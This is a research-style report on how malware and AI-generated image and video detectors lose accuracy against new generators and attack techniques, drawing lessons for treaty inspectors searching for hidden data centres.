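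AV-Comparatives' list of its *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* ends with the 2015 test. The laboratory's current tests use products with the latest updates. In its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 products with internet access protected a Windows computer from an average of 99.79% of 10,000 malicious files. The worst result was 99.09%.

These figures come from a much easier task. The testers stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and ran the test in early March, so the companies had about a month to learn about even the newest ones. Many products also query their maker's servers, which gather reports from customers around the world. When the testers took the products offline and only scanned the files, the average fell to 91.2% and the lowest score to 56.1%, even with current updates. An inspectorate would have no comparable stream of reports.

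SE Labs, a British testing company, reported a more favourable result for frozen detectors in its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018). The testers exposed an early 2015 version of the antivirus product CylancePROTECT to threats from 2016, 2017 and 2018. The threats first appeared 11 to 33 months after the product's detection model was created, with an average of 25 months. The testers judged the model generally effective against threats that appeared a little over two years later.

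This is good evidence that a frozen classifier can recognise some attacks years in advance, but it gives little idea of how many the classifier would miss. According to SE Labs' *Predictably evil*, an account of the same work, the testers used threats from well-publicised attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware. It also reports that Cylance supported the project. Malware that spreads around the world within hours has less need to stay hidden than malware meant to last for years.

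### Stuxnet and Flame

Malware built by governments is a closer parallel to treaty evasion. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, discovered it in June 2010, about a year after the versions then circulating began to spread. In 2013 the security company Symantec described an older version that somebody had uploaded to a public scanning service in November 2007. Antivirus companies had had access to the file for more than five years before anyone recognised it.

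Flame, a large espionage program found mainly in the Middle East, came to light in May 2012. A few days later, Mikko Hyppönen, then chief research officer at the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, wrote in *Wired* that his company had found copies in its own archive dating from 2010 and 2011. They had arrived through automated reporting, but the system had never flagged them for an analyst to examine. Other companies had made similar discoveries. Hyppönen called this a failure for F-Secure and for the antivirus industry, and argued that ordinary commercial products cannot protect against well-funded states. Such attackers can buy the products and test their malware against them before using it.

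In both cases, the companies already had the files but failed to pick them out from the huge number of others that arrived every day. An inspectorate with years of satellite images and power records could similarly miss evidence of a violation that it already holds.

Products have since become good at detecting state malware that analysts have already described. AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) examined tools used by "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled groups, often backed by governments, that try to stay inside a target's network for a long time. Consumer products protected well against known tools, especially once the malware started running. The test covered 14 products and 7,579 files from 126 publicly documented groups, according to *AV-Comparatives Publishes APT Detection Coverage 2026 for Consumers* (2026), a press release carried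 by the news agency AAP. The test could not include undiscovered malware, such as any present-day equivalent of Flame.

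## How image and video detectors fare against new generators

In 2020 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a detector, since known as CNNSpot, on images from a single GAN called ProGAN, and it also recognised images from other generators of the same kind. Six years later, CNNSpot came last in a comparison of 23 detectors.

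### Published detectors on 291 generators

*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 published detection methods, some in several versions, without retraining them. The tests used 12 datasets covering 291 generators and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The best detector, Community Forensics, averaged 75% or 78% accuracy (the paper gives both figures), and CNNSpot averaged 37.5%.

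Newer generators were much harder to detect. Average accuracy across all detectors fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those released in 2024. Accuracy was 87% for ProGAN and 73% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24% for Midjourney v7 and 18% for Adobe's Firefly v4. A few detectors remained almost perfect on many recent generators, while many others failed almost completely.

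The average detector's 18% accuracy on Firefly v4 probably comes from a test without any real images, so it doesn't show that detectors do worse than guessing. Ren and colleagues took Firefly v4, Midjourney v7 and other difficult generators from a collection that they label "MNW_fake". *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes an image section with 250 synthetic images from each of 43 generators. On synthetic images alone, accuracy is the same as the true positive rate, so the average detector would have missed 82% of the Firefly v4 images. If the test had included an equal number of real photographs and the detectors had recognised 95% of them, their accuracy would have been 56.5%.

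This also makes the decline by year harder to interpret. If the tests of older generators included real images and the tests of newer ones did not, part of the fall from 79% to 38% comes from the change of test. The test sets cannot all be balanced, although Ren and colleagues describe them that way. The detector UnivFD scored 0.2% on one dataset. To score that low on an even mix of real and synthetic images, it would have had to mislabel nearly all of both.

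There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The paper gives the number of detectors as 19, 21 or 23 in different places. Four of its ten authors gave email addresses at Scam.ai, a deepfake detection company that might benefit from doubts about free detectors.

In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 trained detectors on seven standard collections and on eight collections of images from recent generators. They report AUROC, which requires real images as well as synthetic ones, so their test avoids the problem of missing real images. Here too, all 11 detectors did worse on the recent generators. B-Free fell from 0.96 to 0.67 and SimplicityPrevails from 0.98 to 0.87, while the smallest decline was from 0.94 to 0.90. Xu and colleagues were presenting a competing detector, but they ran the older ones with the original developers' code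 and settings.

Some of the failures in the larger comparison came from the fixed threshold. Ren and colleagues found detectors that had an AUROC above 0.8 on a dataset but labelled fewer than half of its images correctly.

Past results were also a poor guide to which detector to choose. SAFE, one of the highest-ranked detectors overall, was 99.8% accurate on one widely used dataset and 3.2% accurate on another. The correlation between detector rankings on any two datasets ranged from 0.01, practically no relationship, to 0.87. An inspectorate that chose the detector that did best on one test could easily end up with one of the worst for the next concealment method.

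The study did not systematically test generators designed to evade detection. The detectors began to miss generated images even though most companies that make image generators are trying to please customers rather than evade detection.

### Video generators of 2025 and 2026

Video detectors face a larger change, because the newest generators create an entire scene, while older deepfake programs altered a face in existing footage. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors trained on the older kind of fake recognize the newer kind. They collected 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking for five seconds, and had an AI model write a description of each. They gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. With three of the generators, they also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip.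 The resulting 2,420 synthetic clips showed much the same people, clothes and backgrounds as the real ones, so a detector could gain little from differences in subject matter.

All nine detectors in the test were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The table compares their AUROC on DF26 and on CelebDF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated portraits.

| Detector | CelebDF++ | DF26 |
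|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.923 | 0.631 |
| GenD-PE | 0.899 | 0.697 |
| GenD-CLIP | 0.852 | 0.542 |
| GenD-DINO | 0.826 | 0.547 |
| DFD-HR | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| FSFM | 0.796 | 0.526 |
| Effort | 0.787 | 0.440 |
| ForAda | 0.756 | 0.566 |

DFD-FCG fell from first place to eighth on the new videos, where it did no better than guessing. GenD-PE did best, but it still rated a randomly chosen synthetic clip as less likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one about 30% of the time.

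CelebDF++ was also new to these detectors, but several did well on it. They could recognise the output of new programs that manipulate faces, but most had little success with programs that generate the whole picture. An inspectorate might likewise detect a new version of a known concealment method but often miss a new kind of method.

Results for single generators were more extreme. On clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, Effort had an AUROC of 0.136, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It evidently responded to some difference between real and synthetic clips, but scored them in the wrong direction. An engineer with a few labelled examples could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.864, but an inspector without any would be safer ignoring Effort.

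Shykula and colleagues also showed clips to an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities. The viewers recognised 52.6% of the synthetic clips in DF26, compared with 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++. The paper describes 52.6% as near chance, which slightly understates how well they did. They labelled only 24% of real clips as fake, so by guessing they would have caught only about 24% of the synthetic ones. At their actual rates, they would be right about 64% of the time on an even mix of real and synthetic clips.

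Viewers performed at the level of guessing on one generator, LTX 2.3. They recognised only 25.2% of the clips it made from a real first frame, while three of the detectors did fairly well on the same clips, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84. On Grok Imagine, people recognised 76.5% of the clips, but the same three detectors had AUROCs of 0.35, 0.44 and 0.67. A human reviewer might therefore catch some of what a detector misses, and vice versa.

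### More misses, steady false alarms

The fakes in research benchmarks may differ from those people encounter in practice. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used images from the social network X, where a system called Community Notes lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. They gathered 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025, and an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions. They tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, without retraining any.

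True positive rates fell for all six. Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, the rate for a specialised detector called RINE fell from 74.7% to 39.3%, and B-Free's fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. The general-purpose models' rates fell less, with Google's Gemma 3, for example, going from 82.2% to 62.2%. False positive rates were high from the start but stayed within a narrow range. Over the whole period, RINE wrongly flagged 30.5% of the real images, and even GPT-5-mini, the model with the lowest rate, flagged 15.1%.

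Chrysidis and colleagues labelled the images using keywords from users' notes and judgements by Gemma 3, which may have raised Gemma's own score. When they checked 100 of the images labelled as AI-generated, they agreed with 91% of the labels. Labelling errors could lower the scores, but they would explain the decline only if they had become much more common over time. The collection also includes only fakes that users noticed and reported. If unnoticed fakes are also harder for software to detect, the true detection rates are lower than the measured ones.

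This combination of results is dangerous for an inspector because the false positive rate, which stays steady, is the one that is easy to check. An inspectorate can measure it at any time by running its detector on ordinary buildings. To measure the true positive rate, it needs examples of current violations, and if it had those, it would already know about the new concealment method. A yearly check on ordinary sites would keep giving reassuring results while the detector missed more and more violations.

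Inspectors would not get much warning from the number of alarms either. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 buildings hide data centres, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, and its true positive rate falls as RINE's did. The inspectors would receive about 57 alarms at first and about 53 later. They would probably not notice such a small drop, but the detector would be finding four of the hidden centres instead of seven or eight.

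*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) identifies missed fake images as the main operational danger, because the detector still looks reliable on the generators it was trained on.

### Does every generator leave a unique trace?

These declines could all have occurred because each generator leaves its own trace in its images, and learning to recognise one trace does not help a detector recognise the next. Fontana and colleagues proposed this as the "Non-Universal Deepfake Distribution Hypothesis" and concluded that detectors cannot work on future generators unless they are updated.

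More than 600 simulations gave a detector new training images month by month, in the order in which six datasets appeared. The simulations covered eight ways of updating four models. Some combinations still performed well on data already seen, with an average AUROC of up to 0.915. On datasets that had not yet appeared, the averages were only about 0.47 to 0.57.

Fontana and colleagues also estimated how quickly any remaining ability would disappear. The best score on the next dataset in any simulation was 0.594, or 0.094 above guessing. They calculated that this margin shrinks to 54% of its size with each further step:

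AUROC after k further steps ≈ 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ

For k = 3 this gives 0.515. However, the 54% is an average of ratios between margins, and these ratios are unstable because most of the margins are close to zero. If a detector scores 0.51 on one dataset and 0.53 on the next, its margin triples, although both scores are barely better than guessing.

The evidence is narrower than the large number of simulations suggests, because they all use the same six datasets and so contain only five steps from one dataset to the next. The four models are small enough to run on a phone, and each was trained on at most 64,000 different images out of about 5.8 million. Their failure does not show that a larger model with more varied training would also fail.

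The last of the five steps is evidence against the explanation. The fifth and sixth datasets share a generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet no detector trained on the fifth scored above 0.594 on the sixth. Something other than a change of generator must have lowered the scores, perhaps image size, since the images in the sixth dataset are only 32 by 32 pixels.

*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that detectors learn features specific to particular generators. The researchers used two generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5, to imitate diagrams and charts from the same scientific papers, then converted all the images to the same format and matched their sizes. These steps removed many of the differences in subject and format that complicate other comparisons.

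After training on Nano Banana figures, Effort recognised 97.6% of other Nano Banana figures but only 28.4% of those from GPT-image-1.5. It also labelled 99.7% of real figures correctly, so here too its false alarm rate would not have revealed the problem. When trained on GPT-image-1.5 instead, it recognised 99.0% of GPT-image-1.5 figures and 52.0% of Nano Banana figures. Across nine detectors, the average true positive rate fell from 83.3% on the familiar generator to 48.7% on the other after training on Nano Banana, and from 87.5% to 26.1% after training on GPT-image-1.5.

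After training on Nano Banana images, the NPR detector caught 87.7% of GPT figures, much more than the other detectors. But it also wrongly flagged about a third of real figures, which would make it useless for most screening.

Effort flagged 28.4% of figures from the generator it wasn't trained on, but only about 0.3% of real ones. If the two generators had nothing detectable in common, those rates should have been about the same. Their traces apparently overlap, but too little for a detector trained on one generator to be reliable on the other.

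How much they overlap depends on the generators. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on just 71 real clips and their synthetic counterparts, made by only one of their generators, the version of HunyuanVideo 1.5 that starts from a real image. The table shows the detector's AUROC, before and after retraining, on four commercial generators that supplied none of the training clips.

| Test generator | Trained on FaceForensics++ | Retrained on HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
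|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.968 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.710 | 0.699 |

A small number of recent examples therefore made the detector much better at recognising three generators it had never seen, which could not happen if every trace were unique. Kling was the exception. The choice of training generator also mattered, and nobody could have known beforehand which of the three tested would help. When Shykula and colleagues used clips from Wan 2.2 instead, the average over all generators barely changed, and with LTX 2.3 it fell.

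Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the original failure to outdated training data, and a test on still images fits that view. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares four existing detectors after retraining them on the same images. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on 33 generators and from 0.83 to 0.89 on the 14 released after December 2024. B-Free scored 0.89 on those 14, whereas the version Xu and colleagues tested scored 0.67 on recent generators. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the test images differed, but better training data could account for much of the gap.

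Engineers can collect images and videos from a new generator within hours of its release by typing prompts into it, but treaty inspectors have no comparable way to get examples of a concealment method that a government has kept secret.

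## Detectors that do recognise images from new generators

Without any updates, some detectors do far better on new generators than most of the detectors in the last section. Their builders start from a vision foundation model, a large image model trained on web-scale data whose internal features can be used for other tasks. These results are the strongest evidence that a detector doesn't have to fail whenever the technique changes.

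### One linear layer on a foundation model

Many of these detectors use DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025. DINOv3 turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, which were not designed to reveal fakes. Meta trained it on about 1.7 billion web images without captions, adjusting it until it produced similar features for different crops and distorted versions of the same image.

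To build a detector, engineers freeze the foundation model, so that its internal settings stay as they are, and train a single linear layer on top of it. The layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

Here f₁ to fₙ are the image's features, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Training sets only the weights and the constant, so the layer cannot learn to extract anything new from the pixels. If the detector recognises images from an unfamiliar generator, the features already contained the information needed to do so.

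In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear layers on real photographs and images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the detectors on GenImage, a standard collection covering eight generators; on four collections of images from social media and online communities; and on AIGI-Now, which covers nine recent generators. The table shows accuracy averaged over real and synthetic images, so guessing would give 50%.

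| Foundation model | GenImage | Images found online | AIGI-Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 93.8% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 89.2% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
| MetaCLIP | 76.6% | 65.4% | 89.2% |
| SigLIP | 85.1% | 61.0% | 85.2% |

GenImage includes Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself and its close successor, version 1.5. Without those two, DINOv3 still averages 95.4%.

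Specialised detectors did much worse on the images found online. Ten of the eleven that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 52% and 64%, and the other, DDA, scored 85.0%. Most failed by missing fakes. On the Chameleon collection, for example, the detector NPR recognised 99.9% of the real images but only 4.6% of the synthetic ones.

The choice of foundation model matters a great deal. UnivFD, one of the ten weak detectors, also consists of a linear layer on a frozen foundation model, but it uses CLIP, from 2021. DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, scored only 63.6% on the images found online. DINOv3 is not always the best choice either, since even the original MetaCLIP beat it on AIGI-Now. One of the detectors that did worse on recent generators in Xu and colleagues' test came from this project, and several detectors that did badly on DF26 used foundation models.

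Chameleon has a flaw that might have inflated some scores. Pandey (*Déjà VAE*, 2026) found that all its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 synthetic images is. But Zhou and colleagues' detectors could not have learned this difference in training, and DINOv3 scored higher on the other three collections than on Chameleon. Cai, Tan and colleagues (*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026) trained their own linear layer on DINOv3 and got a similar result, 94.3% over nine sets of images found online.

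Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, tested detectors on images from ten generators after training them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. The largest DINOv3 model averaged an AUROC of 0.988, which rose to 0.995 when they let training adjust the foundation model slightly. Excluding Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the test results lowers these averages only to 0.986 and 0.994. A small version of DINOv3 averaged 0.896.

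Two of the ten generators, PixelDiT (November 2025) and Scale-RAE (January 2026), appeared after DINOv3. They also differ in design from Stable Diffusion, which creates an image in compressed form and then turns it into pixels with part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. PixelDiT has no autoencoder, and Scale-RAE uses a different kind. The detector's AUROC still rounded to 1.00 on both generators.

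These near-perfect scores may be partly due to the test. The real photographs were camera images more than 4,000 pixels wide, much larger than most generated images. In a test with photographs from the same source, Pandey's own detector beat a rival by 4.4 percentage points when he shrank the photographs to match the synthetic images, but lost by 9.7 points when he cropped them instead.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

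In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a linear layer on two smaller versions of DINOv3, which were only 70.0% and 63.9% accurate over seven collections. Both detectors still gave most synthetic images higher scores than real ones, but the threshold for calling an image synthetic was in the wrong place. The less accurate detector caught 95.4% of synthetic images but also flagged 67.7% of real ones.

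Inspectors could correct this kind of error by raising the threshold, without having any examples of the new technique.

Guo and colleagues got better results by studying how synthetic images differ from real ones in the features of another foundation model, Perception Encoder. For each of 1,000 subjects, such as a species of bird, they averaged the features of real images and of Stable Diffusion images separately, then measured the shift from one average to the other. The shifts for different subjects pointed partly in the same direction. After this common part was removed, the remaining shifts were more similar for two kinds of bird than for a bird and a vehicle.

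They therefore sorted the training images into 16 groups by general appearance and gave each group two reference points, one for real images and one for synthetic ones. The detector scores a new image by comparing its distances to these points:

score = Σ gᵢ × (distance to real point i − distance to synthetic point i)

The weight gᵢ is larger for groups that the image resembles, and the distances are angles between lists of features. The detector classifies an image as synthetic if its score is zero or more. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, it averaged 97.2% over the seven collections and scored at least 95% on each, including 96.0% on AIGI-Now. A linear layer on the same features averaged 88.1%, mainly because it flagged more real images as synthetic.

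The 97.2% may be somewhat optimistic, because accuracy depends heavily on the number of groups. On Chameleon, one of the seven test collections, accuracy was 96.1% with 16 groups and 73.9% with 64. If the researchers used such results to choose 16, they tuned the detector on part of its own test data. The number of groups hardly changed how the detector ranked images, so here too the problem was the threshold.

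FOX, the detector presented in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, is a slightly adjusted, medium-sized DINOv3 with a small network on top instead of a linear layer. About 98% of its synthetic training images came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It still averaged an AUROC of 0.974 on 14 unseen generators in the main test, and 0.934 on a partly different set of 14 released after December 2024. Results for individual generators varied much more than these averages, especially at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

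| Generator | FOX's AUROC | FOX's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1.000 | 99.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.949 | 72.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.907 | 76.3% |
| Firefly | 0.900 | 58.7% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.536 | 53.8% |

A better threshold would recover much of the loss on Firefly but would hardly help with FLUX.2 Klein, whose images FOX barely separated from real photographs. DeFake, an older detector with a much lower average, had an AUROC of 0.865 on FLUX.2 Klein, so a second detector could be useful even if it is worse overall.

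FOX's developers also relied on labelled images from outside their training collection, which they used to choose among versions of the detector saved during training. The version that did best on their own collection had an AUROC of 0.950 on five GenImage generators, while the version that did best on Chameleon, the outside set, had 0.997. Treaty inspectors may not have a second set of known violations with which to make this choice.

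### Exposure or a shared trace

Researchers disagree about why foundation models work so well. Zhou and colleagues think it is because the models' training data already included many synthetic images. They found that from 2023, pages from two large communities for AI-generated images became much more common in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers who train a foundation model on recent web data therefore probably include synthetic images, even if they don't intend to.

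Some foundation models learn from images with captions, which often say how a picture was made. Zhou and colleagues used such models to compare synthetic images with a list of words and phrases, without training a detector. Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2 usually matched the images most closely with "AI generated", whereas CLIP tended to match them with words such as "portrait". SigLIP 2, released in 2025 but trained on images collected in 2022, also matched them with unrelated words, such as "urban".

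Cai and colleagues turned this into a detector that needs no training examples. It flags an image that matches "AI generated" better than "a real photo". On images found online, it was 86.5% accurate with Perception Encoder and 91.6% with MoEViE, another model trained on captions. These results would be hard to explain if the models' training data had contained no synthetic images described as such. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that real and synthetic images formed clearly separate groups in Perception Encoder's features but overlapped in those of a medium-sized DINOv3, which was trained without captions.

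For DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues rely on a comparison with a version that Meta trained on 493 million satellite images. A linear layer on the satellite version recognised 12.1% of the synthetic images in Chameleon, compared with 89.5% for the web version. However, the satellite version had also never seen ordinary photographs of people, rooms or streets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of synthetic images. SigLIP 2 also fits the exposure explanation poorly. It did not associate synthetic images with the phrase "AI generated", yet a linear layer on its features scored 94.5% on GenImage. Zhou and colleagues do not make a definite causal claim.

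Cozzolino and colleagues instead attribute the success to traces that diffusion models have in common. To separate these traces from an image's subject and style, they made synthetic copies of 1,000 real photographs:

1. They ran a diffusion model backwards from a photograph, adding noise in a predictable way for a chosen number of steps.
2. They ran the model forwards again, removing the noise to produce a copy.
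3. They repeated this with more steps, so that more of each copy came from the diffusion model.

The copies were almost identical to the photographs up to about half of the full number of steps. The detector's average score still rose quickly, passing 0.5 well before the copies looked noticeably different. The subject and style had hardly changed, so the detector must have been responding to something the diffusion process added.

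The researchers then mixed photographs with their copies. They took the low frequencies, which carry broad changes of light and colour, from one image and the high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture, from the other. The detector's output depended mostly on the low frequencies. Replacing only the lowest frequencies in a copy with those of the photograph shifted the output towards "real". Older detectors often depend on high-frequency traces, which resizing and compression can remove.

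The copies were also less varied than the originals in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this by effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of all variation that lies in direction j. If four directions have equal shares, the result is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. The value fell as the diffusion model performed more of the steps, up to about three quarters of them, so the model reproduced only part of the variety in real images.

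Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, reached a similar conclusion with images from ten commercial generators. Blanking out half the patches in each image lowered DINOv3's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average, while shuffling patches within small areas lowered it by 5.6 points. DINOv3 apparently relies on how the parts of an image fit together.

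The copying experiment provides limited evidence because it used only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The detector had trained on version 1.4, so its reaction to what those models add is unsurprising. A trace limited to diffusion models also cannot be the whole explanation, because in Zhou and colleagues' tests the DINOv3 detector was 99.1% accurate on BigGAN, which is not a diffusion model, and 92.2% on the autoregressive model VAR.

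Both explanations could be right. Exposure may be how DINOv3 acquired features that respond to synthetic images, while shared traces may be why those features also work on PixelDiT, which did not exist when Meta trained DINOv3. To test whether exposure is necessary, researchers could train the same foundation model on two equally large sets of web images with similar subjects, one of them with all synthetic images removed. They would then add the same linear layer to each model and test both on images from new generators. Exposure would be unnecessary if the model trained without synthetic images did equally well, and shared traces alone would not be enough if it did no better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues consider such retraining infeasible for models with billions of internal settings, but FOX uses a version of DINOv3 with about 300 million, so a smaller trial might be practical.

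### Edits, rebuilt images and photographed screens

Zhou and colleagues also found changes that these detectors often miss. The detector using DINOv3 caught 45% to 61% of real photographs in which a diffusion model had replaced one area. The researchers suspect that the unaltered part dominates the features, which summarise the whole image. Effort, a specialised detector that did badly on images found online, caught 77% to 80% of the edited photographs.

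The DINOv3 detector caught 93.0% of the original synthetic images, 64.7% after they were photographed from a screen or a print, and 71.2% after they were sent through social media apps. Its false positive rate did not rise in either case.

The detector flagged at most 8% of real photographs that an autoencoder had compressed and rebuilt. Whether this is a failure depends on the detector's purpose, since the content of these pictures is still real. The low rate fits Cozzolino and colleagues' explanation, because an autoencoder leaves mainly high-frequency traces. Pandey showed that DINOv3's features do contain information about these traces. He trained a small network on rebuilt photographs, and it recognised 50% of them from DINOv3's final layer and 98% from its middle layers.

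However, the autoencoder's trace does not carry over well from one version to the next. An image that came out of an autoencoder changes very little when the same autoencoder rebuilds it, and Pandey used this to detect images from four Stable Diffusion models. With each model's exact autoencoder, he caught 94% to 100% of its images at a false positive rate of 5%, although for one model he identified the right version only afterwards. With nearly identical versions of those autoencoders, he caught 7% to 42%.

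A detector can therefore recognise a new technique that shares a cause with older ones, if that cause leaves a trace the detector can measure. Replacing an autoencoder removes that part's trace, but the new generator still has to produce a whole image, which seems to leave similar irregularities in many generators. Similarly, inspectors could expect a sign of large-scale computation to outlast a sign of one type of cooling unit. But companies that make image generators, unlike a state trying to evade inspection, have had little reason to remove the traces their generators share.

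## Why detectors miss new techniques

A detector may miss a new technique because it learned only features specific to the attacks it was trained on, because the cases it receives have changed, or because violations now look almost the same as normal cases in its data. All three lower the true positive rate, but they need different remedies. For instance, more training examples won't help if the data contain nothing that distinguishes violations from normal cases.

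### Treating the unfamiliar as normal

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined why CNNSpot, the detector trained on ProGAN images, failed on newer types of generator. The table shows how many images of each kind it labelled correctly.

| Test generator | Type | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
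| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (open version) | Autoregressive | 99.6% | 4.9% |

CNNSpot called almost everything real, whereas a detector that was guessing would have mislabelled both real and fake images. When Ojha and colleagues plotted its internal features, the ProGAN images formed one cluster, and the diffusion images formed another with all the real photographs.

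Ojha and colleagues' explanation is that GANs leave a repeated pattern in the fine detail of an image. CNNSpot could sort the training images by that pattern alone, without learning what real photographs have in common. "Real" became a catch-all for any image without the pattern, which they call a sink class. Similarly, if every data centre in a training set had cooling towers and no warehouse did, a detector could get a perfect score by looking for cooling towers. It would then label a data centre with any other kind of cooling as a warehouse.

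This explanation predicts that true positive rates will fall on new techniques while false positive rates stay steady, as they did for the images from X in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. But a steady false positive rate is weak evidence by itself, because a frozen detector's false positive rate depends only on normal cases. If those don't change, the rate won't either, whatever is causing the misses. Ojha and colleagues' test is more informative because many of its real photographs came from collections that CNNSpot had not trained on, and the detector still classified about 99% of them as real.

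The diffusion images did contain signs that they were synthetic. Ojha and colleagues trained two CLIP-based detectors on the same ProGAN images. When they trained all of CLIP's weights, the detector was 50.7% accurate on latent diffusion images, about chance. When they froze CLIP and trained only a linear layer, accuracy was 94.2%. Full training had apparently discarded useful features because the ProGAN pattern was enough to identify the fakes in the training set.

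A badly placed threshold explains only part of CNNSpot's failure. When Ojha and colleagues used each test set's labels to choose its best threshold, CNNSpot's accuracy on latent diffusion images rose from 51.3% to 63.2%.

The frozen detector, now known as UnivFD, only partly solved the problem, since it later did badly on images found online. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) describes a detector trained only on the same images as UnivFD, which were ProGAN images and matching real ones. It averages 97.3% on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark, where UnivFD averaged 81.4%. Researchers had been using that benchmark for three years by then, so some of the gain may come from tuning to it.

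Malware detectors can mistake a new malware family for harmless apps. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) describes a neural network trained on harmless apps and known malware families to place similar apps close together. The network placed half the samples from a new family, admogo, in or near the region of harmless apps. The researchers then changed the training to also reward placing different malware families closer to each other than to harmless apps. The new version placed admogo with the other malware, although its training data included no admogo samples.

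### New families and changes within old ones

In *FARM*, Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) distinguish label drift, the arrival of new malware families, from covariate drift, changes within existing families. A family changes when its developers add functions, disguise the code or adapt it to new systems. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies such changes as the main source of drift. That fits the EMBER2024 results, in which new families reduced the true positive rate by at most about 14 points. But Guldemir and colleagues cite earlier work in which some families hardly changed.

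Their own system assigns Windows malware to families. With only a few labelled examples of each family missing from the original training data, it reached an average F1 of 0.85 on those families, and full retraining raised this to 0.94. Adaptation improved performance on changed versions of known families by 5.6%. These scores measure how well the system identifies the family, which is a different task from telling malware from harmless files.

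Engineers also need to know whether a detector is looking at the wrong features or has outdated settings for the right ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, tested this on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They compared three versions of a classifier:

- One trained on the first three months of 2015 and never changed.
- One retrained every month on the latest three months of apps, but always with the same 20,000 features, chosen in early 2015.
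- One retrained every month with 20,000 newly chosen features.

The unchanged classifier's scores fell over time. Both retrained versions had high, almost identical scores throughout. In the later years, the version with the old features was slightly ahead, even though apps had by then introduced millions of new features and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any recent app. Chen and colleagues got the same result with Windows malware from 2017 and 2018.

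Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, illustrates the difference. If new ransomware writes to ten times as many files as before, the number of writes, an existing feature, takes a new value. If it uses a new encryption library, the presence of that library is a new feature. The results suggest that most of the decline comes from new values of existing features, which retraining can correct without adding features.

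A new family may not need new features, since the old ones may describe it perfectly well. The retrained classifiers also received correct labels for every app each month, a setup that Chen and colleagues describe as giving an upper bound on performance. They also tested a system that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. In this case adding new features did help, but the system's F1 was only about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with more than 0.8 when it had correct labels.

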